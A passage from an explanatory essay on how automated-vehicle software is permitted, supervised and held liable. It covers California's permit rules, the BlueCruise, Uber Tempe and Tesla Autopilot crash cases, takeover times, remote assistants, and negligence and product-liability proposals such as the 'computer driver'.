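Authorities can assume that a licensed person remains the same driver over time, because people change slowly. An automated system's software can change overnight, and a test result strictly applies only to the version tested. An update that fixes one fault may introduce another, and if the software learned to drive from data, it is hard to predict which behaviours an update will leave unchanged.

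A full road test for every update would delay all updates, including safety fixes. Simulation is more practical. The Autoware laps took about 936 hours on several rented cloud servers, and more servers would shorten that. But to test a commercial system this way, a regulator would need a copy of the company's software that runs in the simulator, and would still need some way to test the sensors. Smith wants companies to keep updating their safety cases for as long as the vehicles are in use, which could be decades.

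### California's permits

California has rebuilt much of the licensing process for companies. The California DMV announced the current rules on 28 April in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

| | Human driver | Automated driving system in California |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence before permission | Theory test and a drive with an examiner | Test miles, incident data and a safety case |
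| Stages | Learner, then often a restricted licence | Testing with a safety driver, driverless testing, deployment |
| Renewal | At intervals | For testing permits, but not for deployment |
| Offences | Fines and points | Notices to the company, without points |
| Loss of permission | Usually for a set period | Until the company has dealt with the problem |

Ordinary cars have to complete 50,000 test miles at each of the two testing stages, and heavy trucks 500,000. At the human crash rate that the Michigan researchers used, an average driver has about an 86% chance of covering 50,000 miles without a crash, so a clean record over that distance proves little. Direct statistical proof would take millions of miles. At its estimated crash rate, Autoware would have had about 150 crashes over 50,000 miles. The mileage rule is therefore another minimum screen. The company must then satisfy the DMV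 that its system poses no "unreasonable risk", which the rules do not define, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026). DMV staff review the safety case and may consult outside experts.

Companies have to renew their testing permits under California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. A deployment permit has no expiry date. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, it lasts until the department suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up. Instead of renewal, a company needs approval for any of seven changes:

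- a different SAE level
- a new type of road
- a maximum speed more than 15 mph higher
- a new geographic area
- the removal of a restricted condition, such as a type of weather
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation

For an ordinary car, such a change requires another 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case.

New software is not on the list. As the rules are written, a company could replace the entire driving program and keep its permit, as long as the cars kept operating under the conditions already approved. Software is left out because the rules oblige companies to update their systems when safety requires it and whenever traffic law changes, and a 25,000-mile test before each update would defeat the purpose of that requirement. Still, the omission leaves a large gap in a scheme that otherwise resembles licensing, because the cars might end up running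 a different program from the one the department approved. Officials can ask for the software version when they investigate an incident, but by then the new program is already on the road.

The rules also don't set a number of police notices at which a company would lose its permit. A fixed total like Britain's 12 points would make little sense for a fleet. If each of 4,488 cars committed one recorded offence every ten years, the company would reach 12 offences in about ten days. Regulators would need a rate per mile, and California collects the mileage every quarter. They would also have to allow for the many offences that no officer sees.

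The DMV has more options when it suspends a company than a court has with a careless driver. It can reduce the size of the fleet, bar it from certain areas or types of road, shorten its hours or require a human in the car. November's freeway ban on Waymo was a restriction by road type. The department can also stop a company's driverless cars altogether, as it did with General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise in 2023. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can act immediately, and the company can then request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days.

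None of these restrictions has to end on a particular date. A company gets its permission back when it satisfies the department that it has dealt with the problem. A six-month ban may make a human driver more careful, but it would not change how the same software drives.

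## Who has to pay attention when the car drives itself?

California's permit rules apply to companies, and a robotaxi's passengers can sleep during the ride. But most cars that can steer themselves belong to private owners, who sit behind the wheel while the car steers. How attentive the owner has to be depends on the kind of system.

Narrower bans support the human driver's general duty to pay attention. In Britain, a driver who uses a hand-held phone gets six penalty points and a £200 fine. American truckers carrying freight between states may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour working day before taking ten hours off. Police can't see directly whether someone is paying attention, so lawmakers have banned things that reduce attention and leave evidence, such as a phone in the hand or too many hours in a logbook.

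All these rules assume that the person watching the road is also steering. With driver assistance, a person may have to watch the road without steering, and people are rather bad at that.

### Supervising a driver assistance system

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth ran the classic experiment to find out why British radar operators missed submarines late in their shifts. Volunteers watched a pointer tick around a blank dial for two hours and pressed a key whenever it moved two steps instead of one, which happened 12 times every half hour. They missed about one in six of these double steps in the first half hour and about one in four after that.

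A motorway is more interesting than the blank dial Mackworth's volunteers watched, and a stopped car is easier to see than a double tick. But the volunteers had something to catch every few minutes, while a good driver assistance system may go for months without a serious mistake. According to *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, a guide to supervising such systems, people watch automation that works well diligently for a fairly short time and then become complacent. The better the system works, the less practice its supervisor gets at catching errors, and the less reason they see to look for them.

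Carmakers try to counter this with driver monitoring. Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, uses a camera to check where the driver is looking. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot issue regulations, looked into two BlueCruise crashes from early 2024 that killed three people. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) shows how drivers could pass the camera's check without watching the road.

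In San Antonio, a Ford doing about 75 mph hit a car that had stopped in the centre lane of a freeway. The Ford's driver had been looking at the infotainment screen. Each brief glance back at the road reset the distraction timer, so the monitoring system did not count a long series of looks away as distraction. In Philadelphia, a Ford doing 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone hit two stationary cars. The driver was impaired and had probably been using a phone. She could have held it in front of her without setting off an alert, because the system could not distinguish looking at a phone in her line of sight from looking at the road behind it.

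In both crashes, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered before impact. The car just ahead had swerved around the obstacle moments earlier, and in Philadelphia the driver who swerved then lost control and hit a barrier, so even an attentive driver in the Ford would have had difficulty avoiding the crash. Still, the investigators found that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes, and they called for federal performance standards for driver monitoring, which do not currently exist. In a news release, NTSB (2026) also objected that drivers could switch off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise hands-free and could set the cruise control up to 20 mph above the speed limit.

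### The safety driver in Tempe

The best-known failure of human supervision happened on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car with an experimental automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had put a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel to catch the system's mistakes.

The NTSB published its findings in 2019. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and it restarted its prediction of her path each time. It recognised the danger with about 1.2 seconds left, but Uber's engineers had built in a one-second pause at that point to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms. They had also disabled the Volvo's factory emergency braking while their own system was driving. Vasquez had a television show streaming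 on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

The board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also criticised Uber for assessing risk poorly and doing too little about complacency. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one some months before the crash. Cameras in the cars recorded the safety drivers, but Uber rarely reviewed the footage.

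Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the next year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, discussed the prosecution of Vasquez in JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023). Uber described its system as Level 4, but during testing Vasquez had the same duty as someone supervising a Level 2 Tesla. Widen and Koopman think the decision to prosecute ignored the problem of complacency, though complacency may help explain why she avoided jail.

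Only Vasquez was criminally charged, and her guilt seems hard to dispute, since complacency is a weak excuse for watching television on the job. Complacency is a better argument against Uber, which relied on one person's attention as its last safeguard but hardly checked whether she was watching the road.

### The Florida Autopilot case

A civil jury can divide responsibility between the driver and the manufacturer, as one in Florida did after a fatal crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot, a driver assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon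 Angulo was seriously injured.

McGee settled separately with the victims' side, so Tesla faced the jury alone in August 2025. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them watching. Tesla replied that no Level 2 system could have prevented the crash. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrides the automatic speed control.

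The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, with Tesla responsible for $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict of roughly $243 million against Tesla, holding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the case as pending in August 2026. The Chamber has filed a brief supporting Tesla, which argues that the verdict would require manufacturers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive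 award to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Based on Tesla's share of the compensation, the reduced punitive award would be about $128 million.

The Washington Legal Foundation, a group that litigates for business interests, makes a simpler objection. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), its lawyer Jay DeSanto argues that there is no legal basis for punishing Tesla when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But the jury's percentages divide responsibility for the harm, while punitive damages depend on how badly the defendant behaved, and a company can behave very badly and still have caused only a third of the harm. Whether Tesla's conduct was bad enough for $200 million is a fair question for the appeal.

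Carmakers have often argued that a supervising driver is fully responsible because the system requires constant human oversight. Robertson (2024), in *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, thinks this is probably both legally wrong and unfair. Carmakers have worked hard to win the public's trust in these features, and product liability law already allows for shared responsibility when that trust proves misplaced. The Florida jury also divided responsibility, but it assigned the larger share to the driver, who had been looking for his phone.

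Few victims are in as strong a legal position as this couple. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the Teslas' own drivers, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). In most states, a driver who is 67% at fault for their own injuries collects nothing. Smith adds that Benavides's family and Angulo could sue only because they were not Tesla customers, whose contracts send disputes to private arbitration. Tesla also insisted for years that it did not have key data from the crash, until an independent expert recovered it from a module in the car. Without that data, the case might have rested mostly on the driver's account of the dropped phone.

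### The fallback user

The user of a Level 3 system may read or watch a film but, as its fallback, must take over when the car signals. The law has to specify how long they have to respond and who is responsible during that time.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on drivers taking over from automated cars. It measures takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate input, typically turning the steering wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. In an earlier analysis of 520 cases that the review draws on, study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. At 60 mph a car covers about 73 metres in 2.72 seconds.

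In one experiment where drivers had to take over urgently, a phone conversation slowed younger drivers by less than 0.4 seconds, while going from light to heavy traffic slowed them by about 0.9 seconds even without a phone. Older drivers did about as well as younger ones in that experiment, but in another study, where the drivers had been reading, older drivers took 0.7 seconds longer than younger ones.

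People given seven seconds to take over, a common allowance in experiments, often take the wheel in time but with a poor understanding of their surroundings. The studies that Liang and colleagues compare recommend giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds. More time is not always better, because a very early request can look like a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long each driver will need and add a buffer, which averaged six seconds in the studies they compared.

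Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, a system that asks the driver to take over must normally wait at least ten seconds for a response before it starts to bring the car to a stop. That is long enough for a typical driver, but takeover times have a long tail, so some drivers will need more time without having been careless. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* puts thoughtful responses to complex situations in the tens of seconds.

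The UN's broader 2026 rules separate systems that rely on a fallback user from those that don't. A system with a fallback user has to check that this person is available, and has to reach a safe state by itself if they fail to respond. A system without one must always handle problems by itself. In effect, a manufacturer can't count on the user as the only layer of protection.

Britain has gone further in spelling out the user's legal position. In 2018 the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission proposed a "user-in-charge", who would not be a driver but would have to be qualified and fit to drive. Parliament adopted the term in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which applies to vehicles that have passed an official authorisation scheme. While the system is driving, the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives, so they commit no offence if it runs a red light.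 They remain responsible for matters such as insurance, and they can't be drunk or asleep.

The immunity lasts until the car has issued a "transition demand" and the transition period that follows has ended. During that period the car must keep driving safely and be able to cope if the user does nothing. Once the period ends, the user is legally responsible for the driving again, whether or not they have touched the wheel. The Act doesn't set the length of the period in seconds, so it can be matched to the system. The government has aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

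A hard case is a user who looks up from a film, unprompted by the car, and sees a child in the road. The commissions asked in 2018 whether a user-in-charge should have any responsibility to avoid an accident. Since 2017, German law has required the user to take over on request and also when obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer be used properly. This rule seems sensible when the danger is plain, but it weakens the promise that the user may look away, because a court may later decide that they should have noticed.

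### Who gets the blame after a takeover request

The main objection to relying on a fallback user is that a late request to take over can shift the blame to the person least able to act. In their JURIST article, Widen and Koopman ask what happens if the request comes when the car has already put the user in an unrecoverable position. Critics of automation call a person in this role a "moral crumple zone" because the person absorbs the blame for a system they barely control, much as the front of a car absorbs an impact.

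Koopman (2023) gave Congress an example in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*. A carmaker was telling customers they would be able to play video games on the dashboard of a forthcoming car, but it would not commit to taking responsibility if the car crashed while they played.

The objection is much weaker where the law guarantees a transition period and requires the car to manage without the user, as in Britain's scheme. It is stronger in the United States, where a manufacturer's statement that users may look away does not bind a prosecutor. Widen and Koopman wrote in 2023 that no state had adopted the ten-second period, and that a court was free to hold the user of a Level 3 car criminally liable even while the system was driving.

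### Remote assistants

A robotaxi has nobody on board to take over, but it can request help from a remote assistant. For example, a car that can't interpret an arrangement of traffic cones might stop and send the assistant its camera images with a question about which way is open. The assistant answers or suggests a path, and the car's own system does the driving. Engineers distinguish this from remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes from a distance.

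Connection delay is one reason companies prefer assistance to remote driving. If images take a quarter of a second to reach the assistant and a command takes as long to return, a car at 30 mph travels about 22 feet before it can respond. The delay hardly matters when the car is waiting at a row of cones, but it could be fatal if a pedestrian steps in front of a moving car.

Mackworth's findings apply less directly to assistants, who do not keep watch over one car for hours. Their workload is the bigger worry. In February 2026 Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. If each car needed one minute of help an hour, 50 assistants would be busy, and if something raised that to three minutes, Waymo would need 150. A power cut in San Francisco overwhelmed the company's staff in roughly this way in December 2025. A year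 earlier, as Smith told senators, a federal advisory committee had warned about slow communications during outages.

Markey's questions followed a Senate hearing that month at which Waymo acknowledged that some of its assistants worked in the Philippines. The company later said that about half of its assistants worked there and held Philippine driving licences. Markey objected on safety and security grounds.

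Whether a remote assistant needs a licence depends on what they do. A person who steers a car remotely is driving it and should be licensed. California's 2018 rules for driverless testing defined a "remote operator" as someone licensed for that class of vehicle. Someone who only answers the car's questions is not driving in the engineers' sense, but their answer can determine whether the car breaks the law. The NTSB reported in 2026 that a Waymo in Austin had stopped for a school bus and asked an assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly said no, and the car drove past.

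A driving licence would not have prevented that mistake, and it is little evidence that someone can read a traffic scene on a screen in a few seconds. In his answers to the senators, Smith says that assistants working with emergency crews need the authority to act, awareness of the situation, relevant training and the technical means. He regards the company as the driver, acting through both its software and its staff, so on his view it makes no legal difference whether the software or the assistant misread the bus. This seems right, since the company chose how to divide the work between them, and a passenger or pedestrian cannot know which of the two made the decision.

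### Four modes for the awkward middle

In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, Widen and Koopman (2023) propose that state law recognise four operating modes for cars that people and computers drive in turns: testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional. Conventional driving would keep its present rules. In supervisory mode, which covers driver assistance, a person would have to watch the road. In autonomous mode, the computer driver would have primary responsibility for avoiding harm, and the manufacturer would answer for it. Testing would have its own mode because someone like Vasquez is supervising an unfinished system.

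Transition rules determine when responsibility passes from the machine to the human. *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, a companion paper by Koopman and Widen, proposes a period during a takeover in which the human cannot be contributorily negligent as a matter of law. Contributory negligence is carelessness by an injured person that reduces or wipes out their compensation. So during this period, a manufacturer could not argue that the user should have reacted faster.

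Koopman (2023), in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, singles out two rules for supervised driving. One concerns effective driver monitoring, and the other obliges a person to intervene when they could reasonably be expected to know to do so. In the Florida case, the first rule would have made Tesla's monitoring the central issue at trial. The second would not have helped McGee, since any driver knows to look up at an intersection.

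The proposal's great advantage is that people would know their duties before a crash. Widen and Koopman fear that if legislatures leave the question to the courts, states will reach inconsistent answers after long delays, and the complexity of human-machine interaction will help defendants defeat victims' claims. The proposal's weakness is that juries would still have to interpret key words in both rules for supervisors. BlueCruise had driver monitoring, but it took a federal investigation to show how easily a driver could get around it. Until regulators adopt performance standards, courts will rely on expert witnesses to determine whether monitoring is "effective."

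### Truckers' hours

Limits on truckers' hours exist because tired people drive badly, and an automated system doesn't get tired. A truck averaging 65 mph needs more than 15 hours to cover 1,000 miles. A lone driver would have to stop after 11 hours of driving and rest for 10, while a driverless truck could keep going, apart from stops for fuel and inspections. This is one of the strongest commercial reasons to automate trucking.

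The rules are less clear when a person rides in the truck. Federal regulations define driving time as all time spent "at the driving controls" of a commercial vehicle in operation. Read literally, this definition counts time in the driver's seat toward the 11-hour driving limit, even if an automated system is driving and the person has nothing to do. This makes sense for someone supervising driver assistance, because watching the road is tiring and they need to be alert. It makes less sense for a fallback user in a Level 3 truck, who may be reading. But if their hours did not count, a carrier could ask a driver to take over on an icy hill after 15 hours on the road. The limit would have to cover time on call, perhaps at a lower rate than driving time.

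The same issue arises with remote staff. In 2023 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration asked for comments on whether remote assistants for driverless trucks should face requirements like those for truck drivers, including limits on hours and drug and alcohol testing. There is a good case for limiting their hours, because a tired assistant may answer questions from dozens of trucks in a shift and so could endanger more people than a tired driver of one truck.

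## Can a machine drive negligently?

If a tired remote assistant gives a truck a wrong answer and the truck hits someone, courts know how to judge the assistant, because they have dealt with tired and inattentive people for well over a century. They have much less experience with crashes caused by software errors.

A person who sues for negligence must prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Suppose a driver reads a text message, runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's leg. Drivers owe a duty of care to everyone else on the road. A reasonable driver would have stopped, so this driver breached that duty, and the breach caused the broken leg. A witness or a traffic camera may give the cyclist all the evidence they need.

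The standard for breach is objective. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), a paper on writing traffic rules as computer code, quotes the classic definition from the English case *Blyth v Birmingham Waterworks* (1856). Under that definition, negligence is failing to do what a reasonable man would do, or doing what "a prudent and reasonable man" would not. Trying hard is no defence, and English courts hold even learner drivers to the standard of a competent driver.

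American judges often explain reasonableness in terms of cost. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand wrote that a precaution is required when its cost is less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. The test is crude, but it works well for decisions that people make in advance and write down, as engineers do.

### Where software fits badly

*Mind the Gaps* points out that lawyers use "negligence" to mean carelessness, neglect and inattention, and that only human minds have these. Software that fails to slow down for a cyclist is not inattentive in this sense.

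A court can find negligence without finding a careless state of mind, so this difficulty is smaller than it looks. Kingston (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, quotes a standard American handbook on the subject: "conduct is everything." A driver who concentrates hard and still pulls out in front of a bus may be negligent.

Timing is a harder problem, because a human driver makes the important decision at the junction, while what software does there depends on choices engineers made months earlier about training data, testing and the release date. In February 2016 one of Google's test cars tried to merge in front of a public bus, and the two collided. The software had predicted that the bus would yield. So had the test driver, who therefore did not intervene. Google then changed the software to expect buses to yield less often. If a person had made that merge, a court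 would have asked whether a reasonable driver would have expected the bus to yield. With software, it might also have to ask why the engineers set the estimate where they did, and how much delay they would have accepted to reduce the risk.

The hardest case is one in which the company was careful. A person who has driven well for thirty years is still liable for a crash caused by looking away for two seconds. A company may test its software thoroughly, fix every fault it finds and still release a program that makes an equally bad mistake once in several million miles. If the court asks only whether the company behaved reasonably, the victim may get nothing, even though they would have easily won against a person who drove the same way.

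### Proving a design defect

The victim can also sue the maker in product liability, which does not always require proof of carelessness. If a single car leaves the factory with a badly calibrated sensor, that is a manufacturing defect, and the maker is liable even if it was as careful as possible. For software mistakes, the victim usually has to show that the design itself was defective, because every copy of the program behaves as the developer built it.

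American courts use two main tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the dangers of the design against its benefits, and the plaintiff usually has to point to a reasonable alternative that would have prevented the injury. In *Get way more money on your Waymo cases*, Cowan (2026) explains to fellow injury lawyers that California lets a plaintiff win under either test and can shift the burden of justifying the design to the company.

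Smith (2017), in *Automated Driving and Product Liability*, expects lawyers to argue that a system performed unreasonably if either a human driver or a comparable automated system would have avoided the crash. The system's overall record would be mostly irrelevant, because the test is about the crash in question. A jury might also see an alternative design as very cheap, since it could be a few changed lines of code. But somebody has to find those lines and show that changing them would have prevented the crash.

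This adds expense. The cyclist at the red light needed a witness, but for a case against a company like Waymo, Cowan advises lawyers to demand sensor data, camera footage, remote-assistance logs, design documents, test specifications and training materials, and then question the company's best-informed staff under oath. He expects the company to object that much of this is proprietary. The lawyer also needs experts who can explain the evidence to a jury.

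Smith's figures from a database of American verdicts between 2006 and 2015 suggest what this does to claims.

| Type of case | Verdicts | Defendant won | Median award when the plaintiff won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle negligence, all injuries | 81,842 | 35% | $30,000 |
| Motor vehicle product liability, all injuries | 4,706 | 53% | $2 million |
| Motor vehicle negligence, deaths | 2,670 | 38% | $2 million |
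| Motor vehicle product liability, deaths | 230 | 64% | $5 million |

The median product liability award is about 67 times the median negligence award for all injuries together, but only two and a half times as large for deaths. Smith thinks this is probably because lawyers rarely pursue a product claim over a minor injury, since the case would cost more than it could win, so the $30,000 injuries are largely missing from the product figures. Kingston reports a similar gap in settlements, almost ten to one, and uses it to argue that product liability holds back self-driving cars. Part of that gap probably has the same cause.

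### One car and ten thousand

Hand's test gives different answers for a car owner and a fleet. Suppose software sometimes misses a certain kind of faded stop line, so each car has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a crash that causes an $8 million loss. That loss is close to the $9 million that Smith gives as the cost to society of one road death. A fix would cost $5 million.

The expected loss from the fault is $800 a year for one car, so its owner could reasonably decline to spend $5 million to fix it. A company with 10,000 such cars should expect one of these crashes a year, at a cost of $8 million. Since the same $5 million would fix every car, it would be unreasonable for the company to leave the fault alone.

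The fix pays for itself within a year in any fleet of more than 6,250 cars, or within five years in a fleet of 1,250 if the software stays in use that long. For the 4,488 cars in Waymo's November recall, the expected loss would be about $3.6 million a year, so the company would recover the cost of the fix in about 17 months.

A company is also more likely than a human driver to know about the hazard. When a person almost overlooks a faded line, only that person learns from it, but a company can collect data on near misses from every car it runs. It would find it hard to claim it didn't know about a fault that its own logs had recorded repeatedly. Smith has argued that as sellers gain more information about and control over their products, their duties after the sale could grow considerably.

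A jury might well punish a company for doing the calculation that Hand recommended. In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages against Ford, later cut to $3.5 million, after a Pinto's fuel tank caught fire in a crash. Evidence at the trial showed that Ford had passed over cheap improvements. Smith cites the case to warn that the value judgements in automated driving software could also anger juries. If the fix in the example cost $50 million, that would be more than the $40 million of losses expected over five years, so Hand's test would allow the company to leave the fault alone. But its files would show that it had knowingly accepted one terrible crash a year.

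### The case that negligence transfers

The classic definition of negligence comes from a dispute over engineering, although the objections above rest on the idea that negligence is about people's momentary lapses. The Birmingham waterworks had installed a fire plug in the street some 25 years before an exceptional frost made it leak and flood Mr Blyth's house. The court asked whether the company had taken reasonable care over the equipment, and decided that it had, because nobody could reasonably have planned for such a frost.

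Courts have also allowed negligence claims without direct evidence of carelessness. In 1863 an English court allowed a claim by a passer-by hit by a barrel that fell from an upper floor of a flour dealer's shop, although he could not say who had dropped it or why. The judges reasoned that barrels do not usually fall out of warehouses unless somebody is careless. A jury could draw the same inference, which lawyers call *res ipsa loquitur*, about a robotaxi that drives onto a pavement on a clear day.

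Cowan, who represents people seeking compensation, recommends pleading negligence alongside product defect and considers the defect claims harder to prove. His negligence claims concern the company's conduct, such as running the cars in unsafe conditions, supervising its remote assistants badly, testing too little before launch or ignoring earlier incidents. A lawyer can argue these claims without showing that anything was wrong with the software.

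In *Products Liability and Driverless Cars* (2014), published by Brookings, John Villasenor argued that tort and contract law were well equipped for driverless cars and that sweeping new liability statutes were unnecessary. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) extends the argument to artificial intelligence in general. He argues that legislators tend to panic about new technology and write brittle rules that favour large incumbents, while judges can adapt general principles one case at a time. Congress has passed no general liability statute for automated vehicles, so state law and ordinary tort theories apply by default, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Self-Driving Vehicles Liability Assignment in Crashes and Violations* (May 2026). *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which compares several countries, also predicts that American courts will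 proceed case by case.

No American court appears to have given a final ruling on how negligence applies to a car with nobody at the wheel. The $243 million verdict against Tesla concerned driver assistance in a car that a human was driving. In January 2018 a motorcyclist sued General Motors after a Cruise test car collided with him in San Francisco, claiming that the car itself had driven negligently. GM accepted in its reply that the car had to use reasonable care, denied that it had failed to, and settled within months. Cruise also settled with the pedestrian whom one of its driverless cars dragged along a San Francisco street in 2023, and paid between $8 million and $12 million, according to Changing Lanes' newsletter article *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay* (2026). Bay Area Bicycle Law's *Complaint for Damages; Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), filed for a cyclist who sued Waymo, alleges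 that the vehicle's owners or operators owed an ordinary duty of care.

The reply succeeds against most of the objections. Negligence does not require a careless state of mind, it can cover decisions made years before the accident, and juries can infer a breach when the victim cannot show what went wrong inside the machine. The reply is weaker when the company was careful. *Res ipsa loquitur* allows a jury to infer carelessness, but a company with good testing records may be able to rebut the inference, whereas a driver who looked away for two seconds cannot.

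### Leaving product liability alone

Smith concluded in 2017 that existing product liability law, though imperfect, was "probably compatible" with the adoption of automated driving. Companies would pay for a larger share of crashes than carmakers do now, but there would be fewer crashes if the systems were safer.

Smith put rough numbers on this by assuming that the industry would pay 54% of all the costs that crashes impose on American society, including pain and lost life. A robotaxi service would then need to charge about 8 cents a mile to cover its liability if automation halved those costs, and 17 cents if it didn't improve safety at all. He also estimated that replacing an Uber driver would save about 85 cents a mile. He offered these as order-of-magnitude figures, and prices have risen since, but they would have to be very wrong for liability to stop robotaxis.

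This conclusion covers only whether companies can afford the law. Smith's analysis of how well the law would serve victims is less encouraging. If recovery rates and awards stay as they are, a shift from driver negligence to product liability would mean that people generally pursued claims only for serious injuries and won less often, though the winners would receive somewhat more. He notes ways courts could make proof easier, including the consumer-expectations test and *res ipsa loquitur*, and he thinks some developers will pay promptly when their system is clearly at fault. Victims with minor injuries would rely on the company's goodwill or its wish to avoid bad publicity.

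### Abbott's reasonable computer

Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, thinks current law discourages automation by treating machines more harshly than people. He compares three crane accidents. In the first, the operator misjudges the drop-off point and drops a steel frame on a passer-by, so the court asks whether the operator was negligent. In the second, a flaw makes the crane tip over, and the manufacturer is strictly liable. In the third, a computer-operated crane drops its load in the wrong place. The law treats this as another product defect, but Abbott thinks it has more in common with the operator's mistake, because the computer was doing the operator's job.

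He therefore proposes that a maker should face only negligence liability if it proves that its system is safer on average than a person. The court would judge what the computer did and ignore how engineers designed it. The maker would still pay if the computer drove badly.

Abbott's main argument is that once computers are much safer drivers than people, getting them onto the road matters more than improving them. If a human driver causes a death every 100 million miles and a computer causes one every billion, 110 people die when each drives 10 billion miles. Making the computer ten times safer would reduce the total only to 101, while replacing the human with a second, identical computer would reduce it to 20.

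Once computers are safer than people and practical to use, he would have courts judge human drivers by what a computer would have done, so a person's best driving might no longer be good enough. Computers would face the same rising standard.

Abbott's argument is weakest in its description of current law. Strict liability applies in full to manufacturing defects, but Smith explains that plaintiffs alleging design defects generally have to show that the design was unreasonable. The penalty on automation is therefore smaller than Abbott supposes, and if Smith's cost estimates are roughly right, removing it would do little to speed up adoption.

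The proposal could also make small cases more expensive. Abbott accepts that makers would be tempted to exaggerate their systems' safety, and he relies on plaintiffs to catch them. If a maker had predicted one death every 200 million miles and the plaintiff showed that the actual rate was one every 50 million, strict liability would return. A family suing over a death might be able to hire statisticians to prove this, but someone with a $30,000 injury could not.

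### A computer driver

Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, ask legislatures to create a legal category called the "computer driver". An injured person could then sue the manufacturer for its system's negligent driving, much as they would sue a human driver. In Koopman and Widen's draft rules, the computer driver is negligent if it takes less care than an attentive and unimpaired person would have in similar circumstances.

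A cyclist hit by a robotaxi that ran a red light would have to prove that the light was red, but not why the software went through it. That would make the claim cheaper to prove, and the company could not use an excellent testing record as a defence. Manufacturers would keep the usual defences, so a cyclist who had also ignored a signal might recover less. Federal and state regulators would keep their existing division of responsibilities. Product liability would also remain, but Koopman thinks it should return to its usual role instead of being the only remedy for everyday mishaps.

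Legislators would have to be careful about who pays. In the Center for Auto Safety's *Part 1 with Philip Koopman and William H. Widen*, Widen described a proposed bill in Washington State that appeared to make the automated driving system the driver. A system is not a person and owns nothing, so a victim could win the case and collect no money. Even a law that names the manufacturer would have to settle which company is liable when one writes the software, another builds the car and a third runs the service.

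The human comparison can also be too generous. In the faded-line example, a person might miss the line just as often. The computer driver would then have done nothing wrong, even though the company could have prevented one crash a year for less than the crash would cost. To challenge the company's decision not to prevent it, victims would need the older claims about the company's conduct or the product's design. So the computer driver works best as an addition to existing law, as it was proposed. For ordinary crashes, it seems the most practical of the American proposals.

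### Making the company always pay

Strict liability could go further than current product law and apply whenever the system was in control, without proof of a defect. The Changing Lanes article proposes that states grant deployment permits only to companies that accept all liability for incidents that occur while their system is in control. The victim would deal with one defendant, and the company could then recover money from its suppliers. The article also presents this requirement as a test that regulators can run without engineering skill, since a company that trusts its system should be willing to accept that liability.

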